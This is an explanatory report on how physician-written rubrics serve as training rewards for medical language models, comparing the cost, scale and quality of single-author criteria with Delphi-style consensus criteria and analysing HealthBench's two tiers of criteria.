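# Physician Consensus or Single-Author Criteria: Cost, Scale and Quality in Rubrics for AI Training

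## How rubrics become training rewards, and two ways to write them

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading one response. Each criterion is a single checkable statement about the response, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", and most carry points. A grader decides whether the response meets each criterion. The grader can be a person, but in training it is nearly always another language model. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, first used rubrics mainly for testing. Since about 2025 they have also used them to train models. Medicine has become one of the main fields for rubrics because a good reply to a patient can take many forms and no simple program can check it.

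To write a single-author criterion, one physician reads one conversation and notes what a good reply to it must contain. Physicians can produce tens of thousands of criteria this way. A consensus criterion is one that several physicians endorse, usually in words general enough to fit many conversations. It takes more people, often several rounds of rating, and sometimes months. The benefit of this extra effort depends on how criteria are used during training.

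### Verdicts, points and rewards

In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that earned the higher numbers. That number is the reward. For mathematics and programming a short program can compute it, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, carried the method over to medical and scientific questions that lack such a check, with a rubric in place of the program. In their scheme the reward is the points an answer earns divided by the points on offer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a version that leaves room for negative points:

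$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the grader finds criterion $i$ met and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the criterion's points. A negative criterion describes a mistake, so an answer that meets it loses points. The denominator includes only positive points, so a flawless answer scores 1. Clipping raises any negative total to zero.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents a weighted sum of criterion scores as the basic form, but details differ between projects. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) let points run from −10 to +10 and added them up without dividing the total. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) made every criterion worth plus or minus one point. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole list of criteria and getting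 back one overall rating.

A score of 0.7 means little by itself, since some prompts are easy and others hard. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), therefore compares answers to the same prompt with one another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper. The model samples a group of answers, eight per prompt in the runs of Wang and colleagues and sixteen in those of Gunjal and colleagues, and software computes an advantage for each:

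$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The training step then makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the words of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

### Four criteria, three answers

In an invented example, a man on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A physician writes four criteria for the reply, and the model generates three answers. Answer A warns him about bleeding and suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead. Answer B gives only the warning. Answer C suggests paracetamol but also says that a few days of ibuprofen are safe if he stops the warfarin first.

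| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +6 | met | met | not met |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | +3 | met | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | +1 | met | met | met |
| Tells the user to stop warfarin without asking a doctor | −3 | not met | not met | met |
| **Reward** (points divided by 10) | | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
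| **Advantage** | | +1.07 | +0.27 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.37. Training pushes the model firmly towards A, slightly towards B and hard away from C, which is what the physician wanted.

Deleting the plain-language criterion changes the totals to 9, 6 and 0 out of 9 but leaves the advantages unchanged. The criterion was sensible, but all three answers met it, so it raised every score and the mean by the same amount and contributed nothing to training.

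If every criterion behaves like this, all the rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the prompt gives no training signal. The same happens when every answer scores zero. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained on general tasks such as mathematics and code and found that all the rewards were equal in 24.5% of 32,653 groups. In 95.5% of those tied groups, every answer had scored 0.8 or more. In a mostly medical run, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, saw exact ties rise from 2.8% of groups in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. Ties may have been rarer in the medical study partly because its grader gave a separate verdict on each of roughly eleven criteria, which makes identical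 totals less likely, while the general-task grader gave one overall score. In both studies, the ties came mostly from answers that already did well.

Wang and colleagues tried removing unhelpful criteria before training. They started with 25,020 criteria for 2,082 medical dialogues, sampled eight answers to each dialogue from the untrained model, and dropped the criteria it met at least three quarters of the time. That left 14,411. The model trained on the reduced set scored 19.9 on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult subset of OpenAI's HealthBench test of health conversations, against 20.2 with the full set. That difference is smaller than the variation they found when they graded a single model repeatedly, so removing more than two fifths of the criteria made almost no difference. Deeper cuts lowered the score by one to two points. Physicians could unanimously endorse a criterion that is useless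 for training because the model already meets it.

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives larger advantages to groups whose rewards vary little, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes as a bias of the method. Suppose that all three answers had given the warning, suggested paracetamol and left the warfarin alone, and that only one had used jargon. The rewards would be 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, and the advantages +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. One point for plain language now produces advantages as large as the bleeding warning did. As a model masters the important criteria, the remaining ones determine the advantages, so a carelessly written minor criterion can matter more late in training than its points suggest.

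### When the criterion is wrong

Now suppose the physician mistakenly wrote the six-point criterion as "says that a few days of ibuprofen are safe". The same three answers then score 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7, with advantages of 0, −1.22 and +1.22. Training pushes the model towards the answer that tells a man to stop his warfarin, and neither towards nor away from the best answer.

Sampling more answers does not correct for a wrong criterion because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, every sampled answer to a prompt is graded against it. A grader's random errors tend to average out over thousands of answers, but a wrong criterion errs in the same direction each time its prompt comes up, and an accurate grader only makes that error more consistent. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder and probably more common example, in which a user asks for help improving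 their Spanish while summarising an economics article in fluent Spanish. Criteria based only on the literal request reward lists of beginner vocabulary, and training on them teaches the model to follow surface phrasing and ignore context.

A bad criterion corrupts the training signal for every conversation it applies to. A single-author criterion applies to only one conversation, but a general criterion can apply to many. That is a reason to take more care with general criteria, regardless of how hard they are to write.

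Correct criteria can also mislead when combined in a weighted sum, because an answer can miss the decision that matters and make up the points on easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a large collection of model-written medical rubrics. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the criteria that HealthBench's physicians had agreed on as a group, which were not used in training. Grouping the training criteria so that several had to be met together, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of that loss. Language models did all the grading, so the size of the fall is uncertain, although a judge from another model family ranked the methods in the same order. This is a difficulty for anyone planning a panel, because physicians can endorse every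 criterion individually without settling how the criteria should trade off.

### How many criteria training uses

Recent training sets contain far more criteria than any panel could discuss. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses MMOral-RL, a set that is small by current standards but still has 8,672 criteria for 980 examples, with 1 to 39 per example.

| Training set | Prompts | Criteria | Origin of the criteria |
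|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medical set | about 20,000 | 7–20 per prompt | one model, working from reference answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5,166 | 59,378 | three models, filtered for agreement |
| Wang and colleagues, smallest run | 2,082 | 25,020 | one model, shown physician-written examples |
| *MetaRubric*, MMOral-RL | 980 | 8,672 | automated generation |
| Mehta and colleagues (not medical) | 1,000 | 10–40 per prompt | human experts, with review |

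Wang and colleagues also trained on about 8,000 and 28,000 dialogues, and their results show why developers want more data. The untrained model scored 7.0 on HealthBench-Hard, and the three training runs, from smallest to largest, scored 27.5, 33.6 and 37.3. Returns diminished quickly, but the last 20,000 dialogues still added 3.7 points. At the smallest run's average of twelve criteria per dialogue, 28,000 dialogues would need about 336,000 criteria.

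The total of 59,378 criteria includes repeats. Two general statements, one on factual correctness and one on whether the response is appropriate, are attached to each of the 5,166 prompts and account for 10,332 of the total. The other 49,046 are specific to their prompts. One physician spending a minute on each of those would need 817 hours. Five physicians each reading all of them at that pace would need 4,087 hours in total, not counting discussion. Given that workload, it is unsurprising that models produced the criteria in all four medical sets in the table.

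Model-written criteria do not fully replace physicians' criteria, however. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches medical sources before it writes a rubric, and compares its rubrics with physicians' criteria for 254 HealthBench conversations. The generated rubrics covered 50.2% of what the physicians had required, as judged by a model. The study has no figure for how much of one physician's list a second physician would have covered, so this result does not establish that the generated rubrics missed half of what matters.

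### From one author to a formal panel

Several arrangements fall between a single author and a full panel. One is to have a reviewer check the author's work. Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, had one expert draft the criteria and a second review them independently, and a senior reviewer settled any disagreements. This adds one reading for most items and two for contested ones. In a majority vote, several experts judge each candidate criterion separately, and it is kept if most of them accept it. A formal consensus process sets the panel, the rating rules and the threshold for agreement in advance. The best known is the Delphi study, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see the group's ratings and may revise their own.

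Criteria differ in how widely they apply as well as in how many people endorse them. Yang and colleagues describe a range from broad principles that fit any response to criteria written for a single conversation, which are precise but expensive and hard to reuse. In practice, consensus criteria tend to be general, because few projects can afford to convene a panel over a sentence that will grade answers to one prompt. The two general statements in Zhu and colleagues' set account for more than a sixth of its criterion instances, so even a week of panel discussion about them would cost little per use. Some projects therefore adopt a tiered design, adding a few consensus criteria to a large number of item-specific ones. Because consensus criteria tend to be more general, a study that finds a difference between them and single-author criteria may have found a difference between general and specific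 wording.

### Agreement on what, exactly

"The physicians agreed" can mean that they accept a criterion as the right thing to require of a response (agreement on the criterion) or that they give the same verdict on whether a particular response meets it (agreement in grading). Neither implies the other. Any two careful readers would agree on whether an answer calls ibuprofen safe, but the faulty warfarin criterion would still be dangerous. A whole panel might want plain language but disagree about whether "anticoagulant" counts as plain.

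A consensus process aims at agreement on the criteria, but most published statistics measure agreement in grading, which is easier to compute because graders produce thousands of yes-or-no verdicts. In a study by Wang and colleagues, a physician rated 90.7% of 686 criteria from 60 cases clinically meaningful, but one person's ratings can't show whether another physician would agree. The same physician also graded responses, and a model grader matched those verdicts 79.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.578. The match may well be better on ordinary cases, because the researchers had picked cases on which model graders disagreed a good deal. Zhu and colleagues had two medical experts rate the criteria, which is closer to what a panel does.

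Grading statistics need careful reading because different measures of agreement can give very different results for the same panel. For one panel of six model graders, Wang and colleagues obtained 0.999 on a standard measure, Krippendorff's alpha, but an average kappa of 0.439 between pairs of graders. They attribute the near-perfect alpha to lopsided data and treat kappa as the safer guide to single verdicts.

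The remedies also differ. Poor agreement in grading often comes from unclear wording, which one author can fix. At Surge AI, the author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the model grader reaches the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict is reversed and checks again. A criterion requiring a poem to "avoid alliteration" failed this test because the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration; a more exact definition fixed it. Testing against the grader can't settle whether the poem should avoid alliteration in the first place.

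### Three costs

The basic unit of cost is the physician-hour, one hour of one physician's work, whether spent writing, reviewing, rating or arguing. Hours are easier to compare than fees, which vary by country and specialty.

Calendar time is the span from the first draft to a finished list. It can be long even when the work takes few hours, because a round of ratings closes only when the slowest panellist has replied. Delay can make a list less useful for training, because developers want criteria that distinguish better from worse answers by their current model. If a list takes half a year to agree, their next model may already meet most of the criteria when it arrives.

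The number of experts per item is how many experts examine each criterion. It creates a trade-off between quality and quantity. If the total hours are fixed and each reading takes equally long, a project with five experts reading each criterion will have a fifth as many criteria as a project with one.

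## What a Delphi study costs: a randomised trial of two formats

Medical researchers have published thousands of Delphi studies, mostly to decide what a guideline should recommend or what a clinical trial should measure. Their panels rate short statements and decide which ones belong on a list. A panel agreeing on rubric criteria would do much the same, so the time these studies take is a fair guide to how long that would take. It may be an underestimate, because a criterion needs wording that a grader can apply, while a trial outcome can be a bare phrase such as "neonatal seizures".

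### From a draft list to a final vote

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised the Delphi method around 1950 for forecasting. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual sequence. The organisers draw up a list of statements, either from the literature or by asking the panellists open questions. They choose panellists for their expertise and test the questionnaire on a few similar people. Each panellist then rates every statement alone, in medicine often on a scale from 1 to 9, and can explain the rating. After the round, the organisers send each panellist an anonymous summary of the group's ratings and comments, ideally with that panellist's own earlier answers. The panellists then rate the statements again and may change their answers. Two or three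 rounds are usual. Finally, the organisers apply a threshold, for instance that 75% of the ratings must be 7 or higher.

Many medical projects add a meeting to the Delphi process. The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a version designed to identify overused treatments, holds one between two rounds of rating. Its organisers first review the evidence and write short descriptions of patients. Between 9 and 18 clinicians, including specialists and primary care doctors, independently rate how appropriate a treatment is for each patient. They then meet for one or two days with a moderator, discuss the cases they did not agree on, and rate those again.

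### The COHESION trial

In a multi-round Delphi, people can lose interest while they wait for a round to close. A real-time Delphi has no rounds. A participant rates a statement, immediately sees how others have rated it, and can change the rating then or later. *Multi-Round compared to Real-Time Delphi for consensus in core outcome set* (Quirke, Healy and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned randomised trial of whether the two formats lead to the same list of outcomes. An earlier comparison had used different people in different countries at different times, so its results were hard to interpret.

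Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*. Their project, COHESION, was preparing a core outcome set for neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in newborn babies. A core outcome set is a minimum list of outcomes that every trial for a condition should measure. A computer randomly assigned 222 parents, healthcare providers and researchers to the two formats, 111 to each. Both groups started with the same 87 outcomes, and the organisers later added five that participants had suggested.

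An outcome was "in" if at least 70% of all participants rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3. It was also "in" if more than 70% of the parents rated it 7 to 9, however the others rated it. It was "out" only if no more than 50% of each participant group rated it 7 to 9. All other outcomes remained undetermined.

| | Three rounds | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks open, including recruitment | 20 | 14 |
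| Participants who finished | 60 of 111 (54%) | 92 of 111 (83%) |
| Outcomes "in" | 50 | 65 |
| Outcomes undetermined | 30 | 21 |
| Outcomes "out" | 12 | 6 |

The difference in completion came from people dropping out between rounds. In the three-round group, 94 people finished the first round, about as many as finished the whole real-time survey. Of those, 22 had dropped out by the end of the second round and 12 more by the end of the third. Those who stayed did far more work. By a rough count, the three-round group made or reconfirmed about 20,000 ratings, against about 8,000 in the real-time group, not counting return visits.

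The extra work changed little. Over three rounds, the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, fell from 2.17 to 2.08 points on the nine-point scale. In the real-time group, participants who joined after the first 17 left 85.9% of their ratings unchanged. The minority who changed a rating tended to move it a long way towards the group's average. Quirke and colleagues concluded that requiring three rounds had no apparent advantage.

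The final lists differed more than those small movements suggest. According to the trial's item-by-item results, the two panels placed 25 of the 92 outcomes (27%) in different categories, although the abstract gives 26 (28%). In each disagreement, one panel classed the outcome as "in" or "out" and the other left it undetermined.

Some disagreement of this kind would occur even if the format had no effect. Suppose that 75% of all eligible people would rate an outcome 7 to 9. Under the 70% rule alone, random panels of 60 and 92 people would reach opposite results about a quarter of the time. If the true figure were exactly 70%, they would do so about half the time. However, chance alone does not easily explain why the real-time panel was the more favourable one in 23 of the 25 cases. The format may have caused this, or the real-time panel may have contained more generous raters, who would push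 up many outcomes at once. Dropout could also have changed the make-up of the three-round panel. The trial would have needed two panels using the same format to separate these explanations. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend running at least two panels in parallel, with random assignment, because Delphi results are hard to reproduce. A developer who adopts a single panel's list cannot know which of its criteria another panel would have left undetermined.

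Neither format produced a short list. Of the 92 outcomes, 86 were "in" or undetermined in at least one survey, and the organisers sent all of them to a further meeting.

### Where the line falls

Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, compared three ways organisers can summarise ratings: the mean, the median and the share of people who gave at least 7. They used data from two finished Delphi studies, one about newborn care in general and one about gastroschisis, a birth defect of the abdominal wall. The choice made little difference, as the three rankings of outcomes correlated at 0.93 or more in the combined data and agreed best on the outcomes at the top.

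The threshold mattered a great deal. Webbe and colleagues took nine published definitions of consensus and applied each to the same final-round ratings. Of the 114 outcomes in the newborn study, the strictest definition passed 5 and the loosest 44. Of the 87 in the gastroschisis study, the range was 7 to 39. They then compared each result with the core outcome set that the project had eventually adopted, using Youden's index:

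$$J = \frac{\text{core outcomes passed}}{\text{all core outcomes}} - \frac{\text{other outcomes passed}}{\text{all other outcomes}}$$

A perfect rule scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The strictest rule, which required more than 90% of participants to score an outcome above 7, passed five newborn outcomes. All five were among the twelve in the final set, but the rule missed the other seven, so it scored 0.42. The best rule for the newborn study scored 0.92 on that study but only 0.34 on gastroschisis. These scores measure agreement with the final meeting, whose members worked from the Delphi results, so they do not show which rule found the right outcomes. They do show that "the panel reached consensus" means little unless the reader knows the threshold. It also matters when the organisers chose the threshold, because if they had already seen the ratings, they could pick a rule that gives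 a list of almost any length.

Another weakness of a percentage threshold is that an outcome can pass without gaining supporters if people drop out of the panel. Ali, Clyne and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and measuring important outcomes for evaluating the impact of pharmacist prescribing*, ran a three-round Delphi in Ireland in which an outcome passed if at least 75% of the panel rated it 7 to 9. In the first round, 25 of 35 people (71.4%) gave that rating to the cost of a planned pharmacy service to the healthcare system. In the second round, 25 of 33 (75.8%) did, and the outcome passed. Referral to other healthcare providers failed with 26 supporters and then passed with 25 because the panel had shrunk.

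Other ratings in the Irish study moved because people changed their minds. When the panel considered wider prescribing powers for pharmacists, support for measuring the cost to service providers rose from 21 of 35 people to 27 of 30. Only 3 of the 17 outcomes that eventually passed had met the threshold in the first round. COHESION's results were very different, perhaps partly because of the feedback. Ali and colleagues gave their panel a summary of the arguments for and against each outcome. COHESION's participants saw bar charts, and the researchers dropped a plan to invite people with outlying ratings to explain them. Nobody randomised the type of feedback, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a second round is much more worth paying for when panellists can read reasons than when they see only numbers.

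### Weeks, hours and dollars

COHESION's 14 and 20 weeks are fairly typical. Rönsch, Drewitz and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on core domains for hand eczema trials*, ran two rounds and then a two-day meeting. Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine*, asked a panel made up entirely of emergency physicians to agree on minimum standards for Dutch emergency departments. Their study was the slowest here and, because every panellist was a physician, the closest to a physicians' panel for rubrics.

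| Study | Items | People at start and end | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 33 | 35, 30 | 3 | January to March 2025 |
| Quirke and colleagues, real time | 92 | 111, 92 | none | 14 weeks |
| Quirke and colleagues, three rounds | 92 | 111, 60 | 3 | 20 weeks |
| Rönsch and colleagues | 42 | 208, 134 | 2 | 18 weeks, then a meeting 10 weeks later |
| Veugelers and colleagues | 92 | 20, 20 | 8, plus a confirmation round | 17 months |

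Some Delphi studies are faster. *Improving Design Choices in Delphi Studies for Clinical Consensus Recommendations* (Barhate, Sahota and colleagues) describes a consultancy project on cancer treatment in Canada that completed three rounds in under four weeks. It had only 22 statements, and the organisers had asked the panellists for their full commitment. They had allowed three months for the whole project, including preparation and a closing meeting.

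Most of the calendar time in a Delphi study is spent waiting. In the Dutch study, panellists nearly always finished a questionnaire the day they opened it, and the delays came from leaving it unopened. One physician needed 15 reminders. Organisers also need time between rounds. *Inclusive Design Guidelines for Digital Health Interventions for Older Adults* describes a three-round Delphi that ran from 22 September 2025 to 13 February 2026, and no survey was open for 65 of those 144 days. Real-time software can remove the gaps between rounds, but busy doctors can still leave the first questionnaire unopened.

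Preparing for a Delphi survey can take longer than running it. In *Development of a Core Outcome Set for research studies with older adults*, Mc Loughlin, Salsberg and colleagues (2026) plan five stages for their work on emergency care. The Delphi is the fourth, after a review of earlier trials, a review of research on what older patients value, and a study with patients and staff. The team chose a rapid method for the second review because a full one typically takes six months to two years. Rubric writers may be able to skip some of this when good guidelines exist, but someone still has to write the statements the panel will rate.

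Quirke and colleagues do not report how long participants spent on the surveys, and Veugelers and colleagues did not record it, so the hours have to be estimated. The Irish invitation told panellists to expect about 30 minutes per questionnaire. With 35, 33 and 30 people in the three rounds, that comes to 49 hours for 33 outcomes, or about an hour and a half per outcome. Not all of these were physician-hours, because some panellists were patients or policy staff. If the Dutch questionnaires also took half an hour each, which is unconfirmed, the 20 physicians would have spent 90 hours on nine surveys covering 92 items, or about one hour per item. Five physicians who each read a criterion once for a minute would need five minutes in total, so the full procedure takes at least ten times as much participant time per item, which is far too much for tens of thousands of criteria.

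These estimates leave out meetings. Under the RAND/UCLA method, 9 to 18 experts do their ratings and then meet for one or two eight-hour days, which adds 72 to 288 person-hours. Khodyakov and colleagues describe in-person meetings as costly and hard to schedule. Online discussion boards avoid the travel, and data collection and analysis on RAND's own online system usually take no more than four weeks.

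Monetary figures are even scarcer, and the most concrete ones are old. The National Academies' *Evolution in Procedures and Methods for Developing Practice Guidelines*, from 1992, describes the first guideline panels of a US federal agency, the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research. Searching and analysing the literature took up to nine months and cost between $22,000 and $235,000 per panel. Tight deadlines raised costs because some panels hired overqualified people to review papers and sent documents by courier. Panel chairs and agency staff thought that a chair needed to give at least a quarter of their working time, and a quarter of nine months of 40-hour weeks would be about 390 hours. These sums can't be used to price a rubric panel today, because a guideline is a much larger product than a list of criteria and computers have since made searching cheaper.

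Panellists' fees may add little to the cost of a Delphi study. Veugelers and colleagues paid their physicians nothing, and Khodyakov and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which only 8% of Delphi studies described any incentive. But unpaid panels still take up physicians' time, and a company that wants commercial training data may find it harder to get that time for free than a professional body setting standards for its own field would.

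### What the panel adds

The clearest improvements in the Dutch study came from rewording. In one round, only 15% of the panel agreed that an emergency department could do without a plastic surgeon. Agreement rose to 95% after panellists suggested adding the condition that one must be available in the region. A single vote after the first round would have recorded a firm consensus for the opposite conclusion. Another item, the definition of a room for treating contaminated patients, had 79% agreement, above the 70% threshold, but was reopened under the study's rules because two panellists had raised the same objection. The organisers split it into a minimum and a maximum version, which reached 100% and 95% agreement.

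A rubric author could make the same kind of mistake by writing "refers the patient to a specialist" when the right requirement depends on where the patient lives. The author needs someone else's comment to notice the missing condition, but perhaps not twenty people and nine surveys. The rule that two similar objections reopen an item would be easy to copy.

A Delphi also leaves a record of dissent. After four rounds, the Dutch panel still disagreed about one facility or diagnostic item and two medical specialties, and the researchers reported these as unresolved. Training developers could use such a record to give disputed criteria fewer points or leave them out. Criteria written by a single author come with no such record. The record's reliability depends on how the Delphi is run. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against continuing until everyone agrees, because tired panellists may give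 in just to finish.

Anonymity protects panellists from pressure by senior or loud members and lets them change their minds without losing face, but it does not remove deference altogether. Khodyakov and colleagues mention studies suggesting that laypeople in mixed panels tend to move towards the experts' views. Anonymity also weakens when the panel meets. In the second survey round of the hand eczema study, 87% of participants rated cure as critically important and 90% said the same of chronicity, both above the 80% needed for inclusion. At the meeting the figure for each was 13%. The voting there was anonymous, but it followed open discussion, and the question and the answer options had changed. Discussion may well have improved the list, but it also allowed at most 35 voters to reverse the results of a survey of more than 120 people.

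A broad panel also gives criteria legitimacy. The Dutch panellists came from all eleven Dutch acute care regions and from academic, semi-academic and rural hospitals, which makes their standards harder to dismiss as the view of one region or one kind of hospital. Quirke and colleagues note that researchers are more likely to use a core outcome set that they helped to develop. A company that can name a broad panel behind its medical criteria can expect doctors and regulators to be more receptive to them. Endorsements do not enter the reward calculation, so this benefit lies outside training.

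In their manual, Khodyakov and colleagues list several limits of the Delphi method. Panels are small and seldom random, so they do not represent a profession, and different panellists may reach different conclusions. The results also depend on the panellists' expertise and willingness to explain themselves, the organisers' care and impartiality, and the statistical definition of consensus. They also advise against using a Delphi where the evidence is already strong. A rubric criterion on whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin, for example, should rest on the pharmacological literature, since a vote would add nothing. A panel is more useful for criteria that require judgement, such as how much uncertainty a reply should express or when it should send someone to hospital.

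### Delphi panels and language models

A few projects have used Delphi methods to produce criteria for language models. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) covers model-written summaries of patient records. Nine people went through three rounds of a "semi-Delphi" process. Three were physicians with training in informatics, and the others were software developers, data scientists, a computer scientist and a specialist in quality improvement. They settled on nine criteria, including that a summary should contain no stigmatising language and should cite the original notes for its facts. Testers then tried out the instrument until they all agreed on the definitions and scoring instructions. This is a lot of work for nine criteria, but each one applies to every summary. One way to get more use from that work is to have language models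 apply the criteria. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* compares the scores that models gave on the same nine criteria with those of human evaluators.

*Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care* describes a smaller panel of five experts in nursing, clinical practice and health informatics. Over six months, the team developed 32 prompts, some of them based on real cases of inflammatory bowel disease, and used 27 items to compare models. The panel's responses served as the reference. Six months for 32 prompts is slow for training data, where even small sets have around a thousand.

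Other recent projects have kept the panel but dropped the repeated anonymous rating. For *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle mental health conversations, a ten-person panel of clinicians, patients, researchers and AI developers agreed on the areas to assess and drafted the rating questions together. The panel widened the test's scope from detecting crises to holding a competent conversation, a change that rating ready-made statements would not have produced. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a test of medical consultations, three experts independently voted to keep or delete each candidate criterion and suggested changes to its wording. A criterion needed two votes to be kept. This method requires three readings per criterion and no waiting between rounds, but an expert with a good reason for deleting a criterion cannot persuade the other two before the votes are counted.

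## HealthBench: 34 consensus criteria beside tens of thousands of specific ones

A project can spend less on physician consensus by seeking it only for the few criteria it will use most. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, which combines 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations with tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Many medical training experiments report results on HealthBench, and some use its criteria for training.

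The Inspect Evals page for *HealthBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's public version of the test, credits 262 physicians across 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives HealthBench's size as 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Scoring follows the reward formula given earlier, except that HealthBench clips only the average over all conversations, so a single answer can score below zero.

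The conversations fall into seven themes. The largest, global health, has 1,097 conversations that test whether advice suits the user's region and resources. Emergency referrals account for 482. Inspect Evals also reports that 39% of the criteria measure completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

### A general criterion and a specific one

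In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench to test the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. They sent Google 3,611 of the HealthBench conversations as search queries and had GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that HealthBench uses as its grader, check the answers against the physicians' criteria. One consensus criterion is that a response contains no factually incorrect information. Another, for emergencies, is that it refers the user to care with the right urgency. Their examples of specific criteria are "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", which adds 7 points, and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose", which subtracts 8.

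General criteria can be long and still leave much to the grader's judgment. Yang and colleagues distilled 29 general criteria from HealthBench's criteria for health data tasks, such as writing up a patient's notes. Under one of them, the grader must fail any response that contains a factual error or is not complete enough to be helpful and safe. This criterion would suit almost any medical answer, but the grader has to know the facts and decide what "complete enough" means. The warfarin criterion leaves the grader little to decide, but it does not apply to a conversation about a rash.

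The general criteria cover behaviour that is desirable in any illness, such as asking for missing information before giving advice. The specific criteria have to supply the right drug, dose or test for a particular case, and they can contain a lot of local detail. To adapt 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) replaced a foreign ambulance number with 119, American blood pressure stages with Japanese ones, and one form of heparin with another for patients pausing warfarin.

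HealthBench's specific criteria resemble the single-author criteria described earlier, but some lists may have had several contributors. Hisada and colleagues mention inconsistencies between criteria within HealthBench's lists and associate that risk with pooling criteria from physicians who write independently.

### The ratio between the tiers

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the 34 consensus criteria have 30 distinct wordings, because three criteria share one wording and two other pairs each share another. Agnoli and colleagues provide the best count of how often each tier appears, based on a usable sample of 3,474 conversations.

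| | Consensus criteria | Specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the 3,474 conversations | 6,152 | 35,028 |
| Share of all uses | 15% | 85% |
| Average uses per criterion | about 180 | 1 |

In grading, specific criteria outnumber consensus criteria by nearly six to one. When each consensus criterion counts only once, the ratio is probably about 1,400 to one, though this depends on whether the total of 48,562 counts each criterion once or every time it is used. If it counted every use, the 1,526 conversations outside the sample would have fewer than five criteria each on average. That seems too low, since Yang and colleagues found an average of 10.5 in the health data conversations, and Agnoli and colleagues left out many administrative tasks of that kind. Even if the total does count every use, the ratio would be between 1,000 and 1,250 to one.

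HealthBench has about 185 criteria and 19 conversations per physician. These averages are a poor guide to individual workloads, because physicians also graded responses and some may have written few criteria or none.

The consensus criteria apply to 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations, so more than a quarter rely entirely on specific criteria. An error in one consensus criterion would affect about 180 conversations in the sample.

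### Errors that each tier catches

Google's answers did much better on the consensus criteria, meeting 91% of those for accuracy and completeness, compared with 43% of the specific ones. This gap doesn't mean that the specific criteria were unreasonable, since the answers averaged only 283 words and most of the accuracy points they lost were for leaving something out. Because the answers already met nearly all the consensus criteria, most of the room for improvement was in the specific ones.

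The difference also affects how to read a HealthBench score. In rubrics with two or three criteria, 57% of the accuracy and completeness criteria were consensus ones, and Google's answers earned 76.7% of the points for accuracy and completeness. In rubrics with eight or more criteria, 9% were consensus ones and the answers earned 35.7% of the points. A model can thus appear to do well on simple questions partly because their rubrics contain more general criteria.

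Graders using general criteria can also miss mistakes. Of the 861 answers to which the "no factually incorrect information" criterion applied, 93.4% passed. But physicians had named particular inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 questions, and 22.2% of the answers to those questions made at least one such claim. Among those answers that had passed the general check, 28% did. One of the named errors was to recommend testing a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. A grader who does not know the drug could easily pass that advice under the general criterion. Some of the 28% may be grading errors, since the same model made both judgements, but the general check probably missed many real mistakes.

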